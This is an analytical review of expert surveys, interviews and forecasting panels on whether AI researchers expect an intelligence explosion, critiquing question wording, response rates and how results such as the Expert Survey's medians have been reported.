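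*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports a poll of people at a January 2011 conference run by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Thirty-five people responded, about 41% of those polled. They estimated when machines would be able to replace humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity or social skills. The median estimates were a 10% chance by 2028, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2150.

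Sandberg and Bostrom asked people to name a milestone that would make them expect human-level AI within five years, but did not ask how quickly such AI would then become superhuman. A few of the milestones involved AI doing AI research. One person wanted to see an AI as good at AI research as a human, and another wanted a champion chess program written by an AI. Far more people named the emulation of an animal's brain, or AI as intelligent as an animal or a child. Even at this conference, most people do not seem to have been looking for self-improvement as the sign of progress.

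In remarks quoted in a LessWrong post about the survey, Sandberg called it a small study of a self-selected group that "doesn't prove anything in particular". He added that it agreed with the earlier polls, and that people who answer such surveys seem to think about the subject in similar ways. Agreement between these polls is therefore weak evidence that experts in general agree.

### Kruel's written interviews

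Alexander Kruel, a member of LessWrong, asked about speed in a list of questions that he emailed to academics and other specialists from 2011. He published their replies. AI Impacts counts 37 interviewees. *Interview series on risks from AI* lists them, including the AI researchers Nils Nilsson, Jürgen Schmidhuber and the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and people from other fields, such as the mathematician Timothy Gowers.

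*XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) reprints Kruel's interview questions. In one, Kruel asked how likely it was that an AI starting with roughly professional human-level competence at general reasoning would "self-modify its way up to vastly superhuman capabilities" within hours, within days, or in less than five years.

This is closer to the strong version than anything in the conference polls because it specifies both self-improvement and a time limit. However, two years is not one of the time limits. A high probability for "days" would indicate belief in the strong version, but a high probability for "less than five years" might not, since the person could expect the process to take four years. "Self-modify" also suggests a program rewriting itself, so someone who expected AI systems to design and train their successors might have wondered whether that counted.

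Kruel also asked how much harder it would be to build an AI substantially better than humans at science and programming once an AI had matched them. This is an informal version of the question about returns that Forethought later tried to answer with r.

Some experts had trouble with the questions. Nilsson replaced "human-level" with the ability to do about 80% of jobs at least as well as people, according to a comment on *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*. Kruel had revised the questions twice with help from LessWrong readers, many of whom already took the risk from AI seriously.

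Kruel published most of the replies under the researchers' names, so a reader can check what Schmidhuber, for example, answered. Each reply is good evidence of what that person thought at the time. But percentages calculated from the 37 interviews would mean little, because Kruel chose whom to approach and those people chose whether to reply.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom sent a short online questionnaire to about 550 people. They approached four groups:

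- **PT-AI:** participants in a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most were theorists, and many were critical of claims that AI would progress easily.
- **AGI:** participants in two conferences on AGI held together in Oxford in December 2012. Most did technical work.
- **EETN:** members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers.
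- **TOP100:** the hundred most cited living authors in AI.

Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This is much less demanding than the definition in later, larger surveys of AI researchers, which use the same term for machines that outdo workers at every task. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that HLMI would eventually exist, then asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of its arrival, and within thirty.

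| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median date for a 50% chance of HLMI | Median chance of superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| EETN | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

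The two-year answers bear directly on the strong version, which has the same time limit. But the question does not say that self-improvement must cause the leap, so people who expected human engineers to produce it could also give a high number. That would make the strong version look more popular than it was. On the other hand, a machine that only matches typical workers has further to go than one that matches the best AI researchers, which may have lowered some answers.

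Thirty years is long enough for many slower kinds of progress. Kurzweil, for example, whose two dates are sixteen years apart, could confidently say yes to thirty years and no to two. Brooks could give the same answers if he thought gradual improvement would take AI far past humans in a generation. The 75% therefore includes both people who expected an explosion and people who expected ordinary research to continue.

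The paper's abstract reports that experts expect superintelligence less than thirty years after HLMI, but it omits the two-year result. In the body of the paper, Müller and Bostrom state that experts gave a low probability to a fast takeoff.

The published figures also limit how many respondents could have believed in a fast takeoff. The average answer for two years was 19%, so at most 38% of respondents could have given a probability of 50% or more, since a larger share would by itself have pushed the average above 19%. The true share was probably much smaller, because this limit assumes that everyone else answered zero. At least a few people must have answered above 50%, because lower answers could not produce the reported median, average and standard deviation of 24 points.

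The overall figures depend heavily on the AGI conferences, whose participants made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of the replies. In each of the other groups, the median probability given to superintelligence within thirty years was 60% or less, and among the most cited authors it was only 50%. The sample's lean towards believers makes the two-year result more informative, because even the AGI participants, who had come to conferences about building general AI and its risks, gave a median of only 15%.

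On average, the AGI group gave a 28% chance that HLMI would be extremely good for humanity in the long run and a 24% chance that it would be an existential catastrophe. The most cited authors gave 20% and 8%.

Some respondents may have misread the form. Nearly 18% ticked a box to say that no research method would ever contribute to HLMI, yet only 4% said that HLMI would never become 50% likely.

Non-response bias is a bigger concern, because people who think the subject is confused have little reason to fill in a questionnaire about it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI who had given a keynote speech at the Thessaloniki conference, refused. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire", he wrote, and he called any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided. To test for this bias, Müller and Bostrom randomly picked 28 non-respondents from the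 PT-AI and TOP100 groups and pressed them by email to answer. Only three responded. The two from TOP100 expected HLMI earlier than most of their group, so Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected it later. They reported this comparison only for the dates, so non-respondents may still have been more doubtful about a leap within two years.

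## Large surveys of AI researchers

Müller and Bostrom's poll was small and drew heavily from people who attended AGI conferences. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led since 2016, covers a much wider group of people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. It is the best evidence on how many AI researchers expect an intelligence explosion, because it includes three questions on the subject, worded the same way in every published round.

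The newest published round is from October 2023. Grace ran another in 2024, and in July 2025 she wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, in reply to the question *AI researcher surveys with similar results to Katja Grace*, that its results "should be out soon". In June 2026 AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods still described them as "coming soon". The published figures therefore show what researchers thought about a year after ChatGPT's release, and many may have changed their minds since.

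### Who took part and what they saw

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in October 2025. They collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the journal JMLR. They found email addresses for 92% of these people, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. Of the people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question.

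Earlier rounds covered only NeurIPS and ICML. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that 738 of the approximately 4,271 authors contacted for the 2022 round replied (17%).

Before the main mailing in 2023, the organisers tested whether payment would raise the response rate. They offered $50 to a random 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The first group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers extended the payment to everyone, including the unpaid group. The survey typically took about 16 minutes. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", which made it harder for people to choose whether to take part based on their opinions about risk.

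To keep the survey short, the organisers gave most questions to a random fraction of the respondents. Nobody received more than one of the three questions about an intelligence explosion, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The questions had 299, 298 and 282 respondents, so fewer than a third of the 2,778 participants answered any of them. Random assignment makes each group a fair sample of everyone who took part, with a margin of error of up to about six percentage points on any share. But because each person received at most one of the questions, nobody can check whether those who found the argument for an explosion convincing would also have given high probabilities on the other two.

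The 2022 data might allow such a check. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) list 386, 339 and 371 answers to the three questions in that round. These add up to 1,096, but only 738 people took part, so some must have answered at least two.

### An argument that may be "broadly correct"

One group read a short argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself. According to the argument, this feedback loop "could", in less than five years, make technological progress more than ten times faster. Respondents then chose one of five answers for how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct".

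| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% | 23% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Number of respondents | 232 | 386 | 299 |

The median answer was "about even chance" in all three rounds. Fewer than a quarter of researchers chose that answer, though people often quote the median as if researchers agreed that the argument had even odds of being right. The other answers were widely spread, with more below the middle than above it. In 2023, 47% thought the argument unlikely or quite unlikely to be right, and 29% thought it likely or quite likely. Using the midpoint of each band, the average probability was about 44% in 2023 and almost the same in the other two rounds.

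The table does not show exactly how many people thought the argument was more likely right than wrong, because the middle band covers probabilities from 41% to 60%. For 2023, the share was between 29% and 53%.

Grace and colleagues point out that since 2016 most respondents have rated the argument at about even or better, with 53% doing so in 2023. But 71% that year rated it at about even or worse. Someone could therefore cite this question accurately to support either the claim that "most AI researchers take the intelligence explosion seriously" or the claim that "most AI researchers doubt it."

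The chart of these answers in the journal version is mislabelled. It pairs "quite likely" with 0–20% and "quite unlikely" with 81–100%, and swaps the percentages for "likely" and "unlikely". The questionnaire paired them correctly, as does the table above. A reader who trusted the wrong half of each label would conclude that 47% of respondents in 2023 favoured the argument, when 29% did.

The chart's caption also changes the claim by describing respondents as judging whether progress becomes ten times faster within five years of HLMI (high-level machine intelligence). The question did not mention HLMI, and the argument was only that the feedback loop *could* have this effect. Someone might accept that argument and still think the effect unlikely.

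Agreement with the argument is therefore weaker than belief in the strong version, which says that self-improvement *will* take AI far beyond human level within two years. The argument allows up to five years, and it concerns the speed of technology in general, not the ability of AI. Most people who hold the strong version would presumably call the argument likely, although someone who expects factories and laboratories to hold technology back for years after AI becomes brilliant might not. So the 29% probably includes most of the researchers surveyed who believe the strong version, along with an unknown number who expect something slower.

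### Two years and thirty years after HLMI

The other two questions asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and to count from that date. HLMI meant that machines could, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were to consider whether this was feasible, not whether anyone had adopted it.

One group then estimated the chance that machine intelligence would greatly speed up technological improvement worldwide, for instance tenfold. Another group estimated the chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions". These are the median probabilities each group gave for within two years and within thirty years of HLMI.

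| Time after HLMI | Technology improves about ten times faster | AI is vastly better at all professions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20% in every round | 10% in every round |
| 30 years | 80% in every round | 50% in 2016, 60% in 2022 and 2023 |

The 10% in the last column is the closest any large survey comes to measuring the strong version, because the question has the same two-year limit and concerns AI's ability. Müller and Bostrom found the same overall median for a similar question ten years earlier, although they used an easier definition of HLMI.

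Because of the question's wording, the results may overstate how credible researchers find the strong version. As in Müller and Bostrom's survey, the leap does not have to come from self-improvement. The question also counts machines as vastly better if they are "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". An AI lawyer that was only slightly better than a human one but cost a thousandth as much would qualify, even without an intelligence explosion.

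The starting point could have the opposite effect. HLMI requires machines to beat people at every task, including physical ones such as wiring a house. AI might automate its own research years before that and become far better than people at most intellectual work. Someone who expected this would hold the strong version, but might still doubt that machines would be vastly better at *all* professions two years after HLMI.

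The median of 10% does not show how many respondents gave more than 50%. Since the answers to the first question were so spread out, a minority of respondents could well be strong believers.

The thirty-year answers are much higher, but as in Müller and Bostrom's poll, they include those of people who expect slower kinds of progress. Kurzweil's doubling every ten years implies an eightfold increase over thirty, so a respondent who expects a slightly steeper trend could give a high probability to tenfold faster progress.

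### How the answers fit together

Researchers gave a tenfold speed-up about an even chance of happening within five years, but only a 20% chance within two. The extra three years explain some of the difference. If the chance built up at a steady rate, 20% in two years would become about 43% in five, just inside the "about even" band. The figures come from different people answering different questions, so this shows only that they could be consistent.

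The conditions also differ, because the argument starts with AI systems that already do nearly all research and development, while HLMI only means that machines could do it. Companies might take a few years to buy the computers, change their procedures and learn to trust the results. A respondent could therefore think that fully automated research would quickly become ten times faster but wouldn't begin until some time after HLMI.

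It also makes sense that respondents gave a higher probability to faster technology than to vastly better AI. Machines vastly better than people at everything would probably speed up technology, but millions of AIs only as good as ordinary human researchers might also speed it up a great deal, as in the "labour explosion" that Ord describes.

Each of these figures assumes that machines have already reached a certain level, so none is the probability that an intelligence explosion will happen by a given date. The combined forecast from the 2023 round gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. Multiplying this by the median of 10% gives about a 5% chance that HLMI arrives by then and AI becomes vastly better than people within two years of its arrival. This calculation is rough because it treats the two probabilities as independent, whereas people who expect HLMI soon may also expect faster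 progress after it.

Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant "did not overall expect an intelligence explosion" but gave one a substantial chance. This is reasonable if an explosion must be quick. The medians are far below 50% on the two questions with a two-year limit, and only about even on the five-year argument. The two medians above 50% are both for a thirty-year period, which is long enough for the slower routes. If a tenfold speed-up over thirty years counted as an explosion, the conclusion would have to be that the median participant did expect one.

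### What changed between rounds

Between 2022 and 2023, the combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI moved thirteen years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, after moving by only one year in the previous six. The organisers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, so the forecast is the year in which the average probability reaches 50%, not the median person's date.

Yet the answers about an intelligence explosion hardly changed. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 seems to have persuaded many researchers that HLMI would come sooner, but not that it would lead to faster progress afterwards. People who cite shorter forecasts as evidence of growing belief in an explosion are confusing when HLMI will arrive with what will happen after it does.

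Most respondents thought their own field had sped up. In 2023, 60% said that progress in the area of AI where they had worked longest was faster in the second half of their time there, and 17% said it was faster in the first half. This supports a weak form of accelerating change. But the typical respondent had worked in the area for only five years, so they were comparing two periods of about two and a half years, the second of which included the release of ChatGPT.

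### The effect of wording

The forecast dates depend heavily on how the organisers phrased the question. Half of the respondents named the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, compared with 34 years for the second group.

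Both questions about what happens after HLMI use the second format, with fixed periods of two and thirty years. If the same effect applies, asking researchers how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance would have produced predictions of a faster leap. Nobody has published a test of this, but the possibility is a reason not to treat the 10% figure as precise.

Some respondents may not have imagined what HLMI would involve. The organisers asked a separate group when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. This is nearly the same as doing every *task*, but the combined forecast was 2116, 69 years later than for HLMI. Before answering, this group had considered particular jobs, including that of AI researcher. They expected that job to be automated later than the forecast date for HLMI, even though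 HLMI could by definition do everything an AI researcher does.

That inconsistency matters for the explosion questions because the usual argument for an explosion depends on AI taking over AI research. If many respondents pictured HLMI as a machine that still left AI research to people, their low probabilities for the two years after HLMI are weak evidence of what they would expect once AI was doing the research. The argument about a tenfold speed-up avoids this problem by explicitly assuming that AI does the research. It received more support, but its weaker wording and longer time limit could also explain that.

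*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. It also mentions a "moving horizon" bias, in which people place AGI about 15 to 25 years away whenever someone asks. The Expert Survey does not fit that pattern well, since its even-chance date for HLMI was 45 years away in 2016, about 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023.

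The researchers are experts in AI but have no special record as forecasters. In 2023 they gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by about 2050. A mathematician working with AI solved one of those in November 2026. He gave the AI some guidance, which the survey's definition did not allow, but the forecast still looks much too slow. It is as good a record of what the researchers believed in 2023 as an accurate forecast would be, though they may have changed their minds since.

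### The 85% who did not answer

If researchers who believe in an intelligence explosion were more willing to take part, the results would overstate how common that belief is. Grace has examined the problem of non-response bias in more detail than most people who run such surveys, but she led the survey and so has an interest in the result.

About 95% of those who answered at least one question in the 2023 survey finished it, and on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Sceptics therefore did not quit in large numbers when they reached the parts about superhuman machines. In the 2022 survey, only 73% finished. Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey and left without answering anything. They could have seen the first three pages, and AI Impacts says that only the third mentions human extinction.

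The larger risk of bias comes from people who never opened the survey. The organisers looked up public information about random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Industry workers were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the average rate, and people in Asia at 84%.

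The last difference probably made the forecast dates slightly too late, because respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI about eleven years earlier than the rest. Estimates of the chance of an extremely bad outcome varied little with seniority. The effect of the shortage of industry researchers is harder to assess. By 2026 much of the work on automating AI research was happening inside companies, and the people doing it may have had unusual opinions about how fast it would go.

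Enthusiasts do not seem to have made up most of the sample. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, and 10.3% said so about the social effects of machines smarter than people. The remaining 90% or so were not all newcomers to the subject, since the next option down, "a lot", was for people who had thought enough to have their own views.

AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had thought little or very little about those effects. Their median probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. This is good evidence that a few worried activists did not produce the survey's best-known result. It is not direct evidence that the same is true of the answers about an intelligence explosion, because Grace and her colleagues compared groups mainly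 by the dates they gave for HLMI and by how good or bad they expected its effects to be, and people can fear AI without expecting it to improve itself rapidly.

There is a little direct evidence that some people decline to take part because of their opinions. In the 2024 round, Grace added a link that people could use to explain why they did not want to participate. Of the twelve who did, two said that one of their reasons was to prevent consequences they expected from such research. They thought it might help campaigns to slow AI down, or draw attention away from present problems and toward "long-term" risks. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to show how common this is.

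Selection bias can also arise before the survey invitations go out, when people choose their careers. People who think AI will never amount to much are less likely to work on it, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that surveys may therefore include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field. A perfect response rate would not remove this bias. It matters only if someone uses the results to estimate the truth, or the opinions of scientists in general, rather than the opinions of AI researchers.

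### Surveys about scaling, risk and slowing down

Writers sometimes cite other large surveys on related matters as evidence for or against belief in an intelligence explosion. A 2025 report by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

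This is strong evidence that those researchers doubted one route to AGI at the time. It does not show that they doubted AGI itself or expected slow progress once it was achieved. *Foom and Doom 1* predicts a sudden leap to superintelligence on the grounds that a new kind of AI, different from today's language models, will make it possible. A researcher with that view could have answered with the 76%, while one who thought scaling would reach AGI but progress would then level off would have answered with the minority.

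O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 4,250 people, a sample 53% larger than the Expert Survey's. AI Impacts, which ran the Expert Survey, criticises their methods because the response rate was 4%, the selection of the population was not transparent, and a fifth of the completed questionnaires were apparently excluded. AI Impacts is judging a rival survey, but a 4% response rate does leave more room for non-response bias than the Expert Survey's 15%. O'Donovan and colleagues mainly asked about the benefits, risks and governance of AI, so the Expert Survey's few hundred answers on the speed of self-improvement are more useful for that question.

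In a 2019 survey cited by Grace and colleagues, Baobao Zhang and her colleagues received replies from 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. The median respondent gave HLMI a 2% chance of being extremely bad for humanity, compared with 5% in the Expert Survey. But Zhang's team changed the definition of HLMI and reworded many of the questions, so the lower figure may not reflect a difference of opinion.

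A 2022 survey of 327 researchers in computational linguistics found that 36% thought it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Such a catastrophe would not require an intelligence explosion, because a system no more intelligent than those available at the time might cause it if someone gave it control of weapons.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems). He takes this as a sign that unease about the pace of AI has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

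In the 2023 Expert Survey, Grace and her colleagues asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents feel most optimistic about humanity's future. Of those who answered, 35% preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. The rise to more than half suggests that opinion has shifted, but the questions were different, and the 2023 question did not offer the option of stopping.

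Even a large majority in favor of slowing down AI would not show that most researchers expect an intelligence explosion. Some might want more time to deal with unemployment or misinformation. Others might think an explosion is unlikely but too dangerous to risk, since a 10% chance of losing control of AI within two years would worry most people who believed that estimate. A survey of policy preferences doesn't distinguish these researchers from people who are sure an explosion is coming.

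## In-depth interviews and forecasting panels

In an interview, someone who gives an intelligence explosion a 10% chance can explain what they took the phrase to mean, which they can't do in a survey. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. The two earlier interview studies it cites covered only eight and five people.

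They invited 182 researchers, and 25 (about 14%) took part. They found seven by searching Google Scholar for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and writing to people who had built tools for automated research or had argued for or against the idea of an intelligence explosion. Eight came from workshops at the AI conferences NeurIPS and ICLR, including one on models that improve themselves without human supervision. The other ten came through personal contacts and through participants, who suggested colleagues who might disagree with them. Some of the personal contacts were made at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study.

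Seven of the 25 worked at a frontier company, defined in this study as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Four used to work at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The paper calls all 25 leading researchers, though five of the academics were PhD students.

Asking for people who disagree brings in a wider range of views, but even critics who have published on the intelligence explosion have thought about it far more than most AI researchers. Field and colleagues make no claim about what AI researchers as a whole believe. Their interviews are more useful for showing how individual researchers combine beliefs that a questionnaire would record separately.

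### Naming a risk and expecting it to happen

Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But 16 of the transcripts include doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds, so at least 11 people must have done both. The 80% who named the risk therefore can't be taken as the share who expect an intelligence explosion.

That is a reasonable position, since people can fear something they consider unlikely. Most of the concerns also don't require an explosion, because faster research would be enough to cause them even if the pace then levelled off. In 18 transcripts, participants said that automated research would make other AI risks worse. One said, "It just speeds up other threat models". In 17, participants feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Six worried about a concentration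 of power and six about people losing their jobs or their importance.

Field and colleagues also defined automation broadly, to include any AI able to "meaningfully contribute" to the development of frontier models. They did this to avoid leading participants towards a particular scenario, so some of the 20 may have been worried about AI that helps human researchers without replacing them.

The figure of 16 counts everyone who raised a constraint that might slow or change the path to automated research, such as a shortage of computing power (11 interviews) or data (5), so it is not a count of people who disbelieved in an explosion. Some participants considered computing power an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more. Only two people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement, so at least 14 of the 16 raised constraints without clearly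 rejecting that idea.

The interviewers asked participants whether they expected an intelligence explosion, but the paper gives no count of the answers. A count would have been hard to interpret, because the definition that participants heard mixes two kinds of growth. It describes AI systems building their own successors, with each round quicker and more successful than the last, as "exponential growth". But improvements that keep getting bigger and arriving sooner would make growth super-exponential. One company researcher told the interviewers that, for planning purposes, they assumed the length of the tasks AI can complete would keep doubling every four months. Growth with a constant doubling time is only exponential, and it could continue with human researchers doing all the work.

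The definition in the list of interview questions describes "explosive growth" that goes "beyond our comprehension" and adds that AI would improve "quickly". In both wordings, the process eventually sustains itself without human help, but neither gives a time limit, so someone could agree with either and still reject the strong version.

By then, participants had a faster scenario in mind, because an earlier question was about *AI 2027*, a published story in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it within a year by taking over AI research. The interviewers described the story to anyone who hadn't read it. Its scenario is clearly the strong version, and it would have been useful to know how many of the 25 participants found it likely.

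Most participants agreed on the early steps. Seventeen described AI that gets very good at programming, then takes on parts of research projects, and finally runs whole research cycles alone. Fifteen distinguished running experiments from choosing which ideas are worth testing, and often expected the second to be harder to automate. One PhD student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while AI models tend to learn what is typical. If so, automation could greatly speed up the routine work of AI research and still leave people deciding what to try next.

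### Company and academic researchers

Researchers at the frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements. Academics more often thought it would take new ideas. All the company researchers said that colleagues regularly discussed AI improving itself and that their leaders encouraged this. One PhD student said that anyone at a university who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

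Participants offered several explanations for the difference. People inside the companies see the newest systems first and have watched earlier objections fail. Academics remember decades of broken promises, and peer review rewards them for finding fault. One professor called scepticism part of academic culture, where a person who doesn't criticise seems not to know enough. Strong believers also tend to leave universities for the companies, so some of the difference may predate their company jobs. The more sceptical participants added that companies depend on investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate.

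Company researchers' opinions are evidence about AI if they believe in rapid self-improvement because of what they have seen. If they joined because they already believed in it, their agreement with one another is mostly evidence about hiring. The interviews can't distinguish between these explanations, since they took place only once and nobody recorded what the participants believed before they changed jobs.

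Secrecy could widen the gap, because outside researchers will be judging the pace of AI from older models if companies hold back their best research systems. According to the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve these systems for internal use. The figure in the results section is lower. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such systems internal, a fifth expected a public release, and the others thought it would depend on circumstances.

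Views varied within each group. The professor who described academic scepticism saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, while one company researcher criticised the "all or nothing view" of self-improvement and expected gradual change. For the charts comparing the groups, the AI model Claude read each transcript only once, and Field alone drew up the list of themes. With only seven current company researchers and nine academics, a few different classifications would noticeably change the comparison.

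The evidence about countries is even thinner. A professor in China said that people there don't think an intelligence explosion is possible, or think it is years away, and that Chinese companies care mainly about applications. Several participants described similar doubts in Germany and Britain. Yet in the 2023 Expert Survey, researchers whose first degree was from Asia expected human-level AI earlier than everyone else. These findings could both be true, since a person can expect human-level AI soon and doubt that it would improve itself rapidly. But the claim about China relies heavily on one person's impressions.

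Self-selection also affects samples drawn from outside the companies. A 2026 survey of 59 AI safety leaders, for example, sampled people who chose to work on the dangers of advanced AI. The survey is a reasonable way to learn what that community believes, but its results don't generalize to AI researchers, most of whom work on something else.

### A threefold acceleration

Forecasting panels ask for more precise answers than interviews do, with less explanation. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025, soon after the release of GPT-5. They asked eight people with experience forecasting AI and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would triple in speed.

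They measured progress in effective compute, as Davidson and colleagues do. The question was whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018, before the first GPT model, to the start of 2024, after GPT-4. Another jump of that size, starting from human-level AI, might well take AI far beyond human level.

The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought a rapid acceleration would most likely come from better methods for refining models after their initial training. They thought a big acceleration in the supply of computing hardware was unlikely.

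Forecasters then repeated the estimate for several hypothetical situations. When they assumed that AI outperforms human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median probability of a threefold acceleration rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. Results on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take a person about a day, would have changed either group's estimates little, because many forecasters already expected AI to master those tasks by 2027.

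The experts gave a much higher estimate if a panel of specialists agreed that AI can replace human researchers. In that case, they considered a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained very doubtful. These experts seem to think the important step is replacing researchers completely, which is also where the usual argument for an intelligence explosion starts.

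None of these figures exactly measures the probability of the strong version. They may overstate it, because the two-year period could begin before AI reaches human level and higher spending could contribute to the growth. The 2029 deadline may lower them, since someone certain of an explosion in 2032 could honestly answer 0%.

Superforecasters and experts disagreed most sharply about what would happen to the world. METR and the institute asked about four extreme events, including global energy use doubling or halving within a year. The median superforecaster gave each event a probability below 0.5%, while the median expert gave each more than 18%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration of AI didn't close the gap. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and expected AGI to transform energy use. Superforecasters disagreed among themselves about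 whether it meant AGI, and expected physical limits and human decisions to prevent such extreme effects.

The results are uncertain because there were so few participants, and METR warns that answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude. The experts also don't represent AI researchers in general, since METR invited them partly for their forecasting experience and only one had a doctorate in computer science.

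### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's main project, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), is much larger. Since June 2025, 339 experts have answered questions about AI every month: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The institute puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Participants usually write out their reasons, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. One of the paper's co-authors is Arvind Narayanan, whom Williams lists among the people who doubt that AI will transform the world very quickly.

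The four groups of experts in those surveys gave much the same forecasts. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch post, reports 408 comparisons between pairs of groups on questions about AI progress. Only 32, or 7.8%, showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 5% expected by chance alone.

This may not contradict the divide that Field and colleagues describe, because the two projects compared different people. Only 20 of the panel's 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the group's median could easily fail to reflect the views of people at the leading companies. The questions also differed, and people who agree about how much electricity AI will use in 2030 may still disagree about whether it can take over AI research. The panel's results are evidence against the broader belief that everyone in the AI industry expects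 much faster progress than economists do.

Individual experts disagreed far more than the groups did. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from differences between people, and the other half from each person's uncertainty.

### A vote share reported as a probability

One question in the first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, but it rarely solves difficult research problems. In the rapid scenario, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human programmer and develops new cures for cancer.

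The rapid scenario gives a level of ability and a date. It doesn't require AI to improve itself, and it doesn't specify how long AI takes to get from human level to far beyond it. Someone who expects a sudden explosion in 2035 might choose the slow scenario for 2030.

Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance. Yarrow Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that these figures were forecasts of how other panelists would vote. Panelists had been asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for reality.

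A forecast of a vote share can differ greatly from a probability. Let p be the chance that a person gives to rapid progress. Let a be the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if it happened, and b the share who would choose it if it did not. The average share this person should expect is

s = pa + (1 − p)b.

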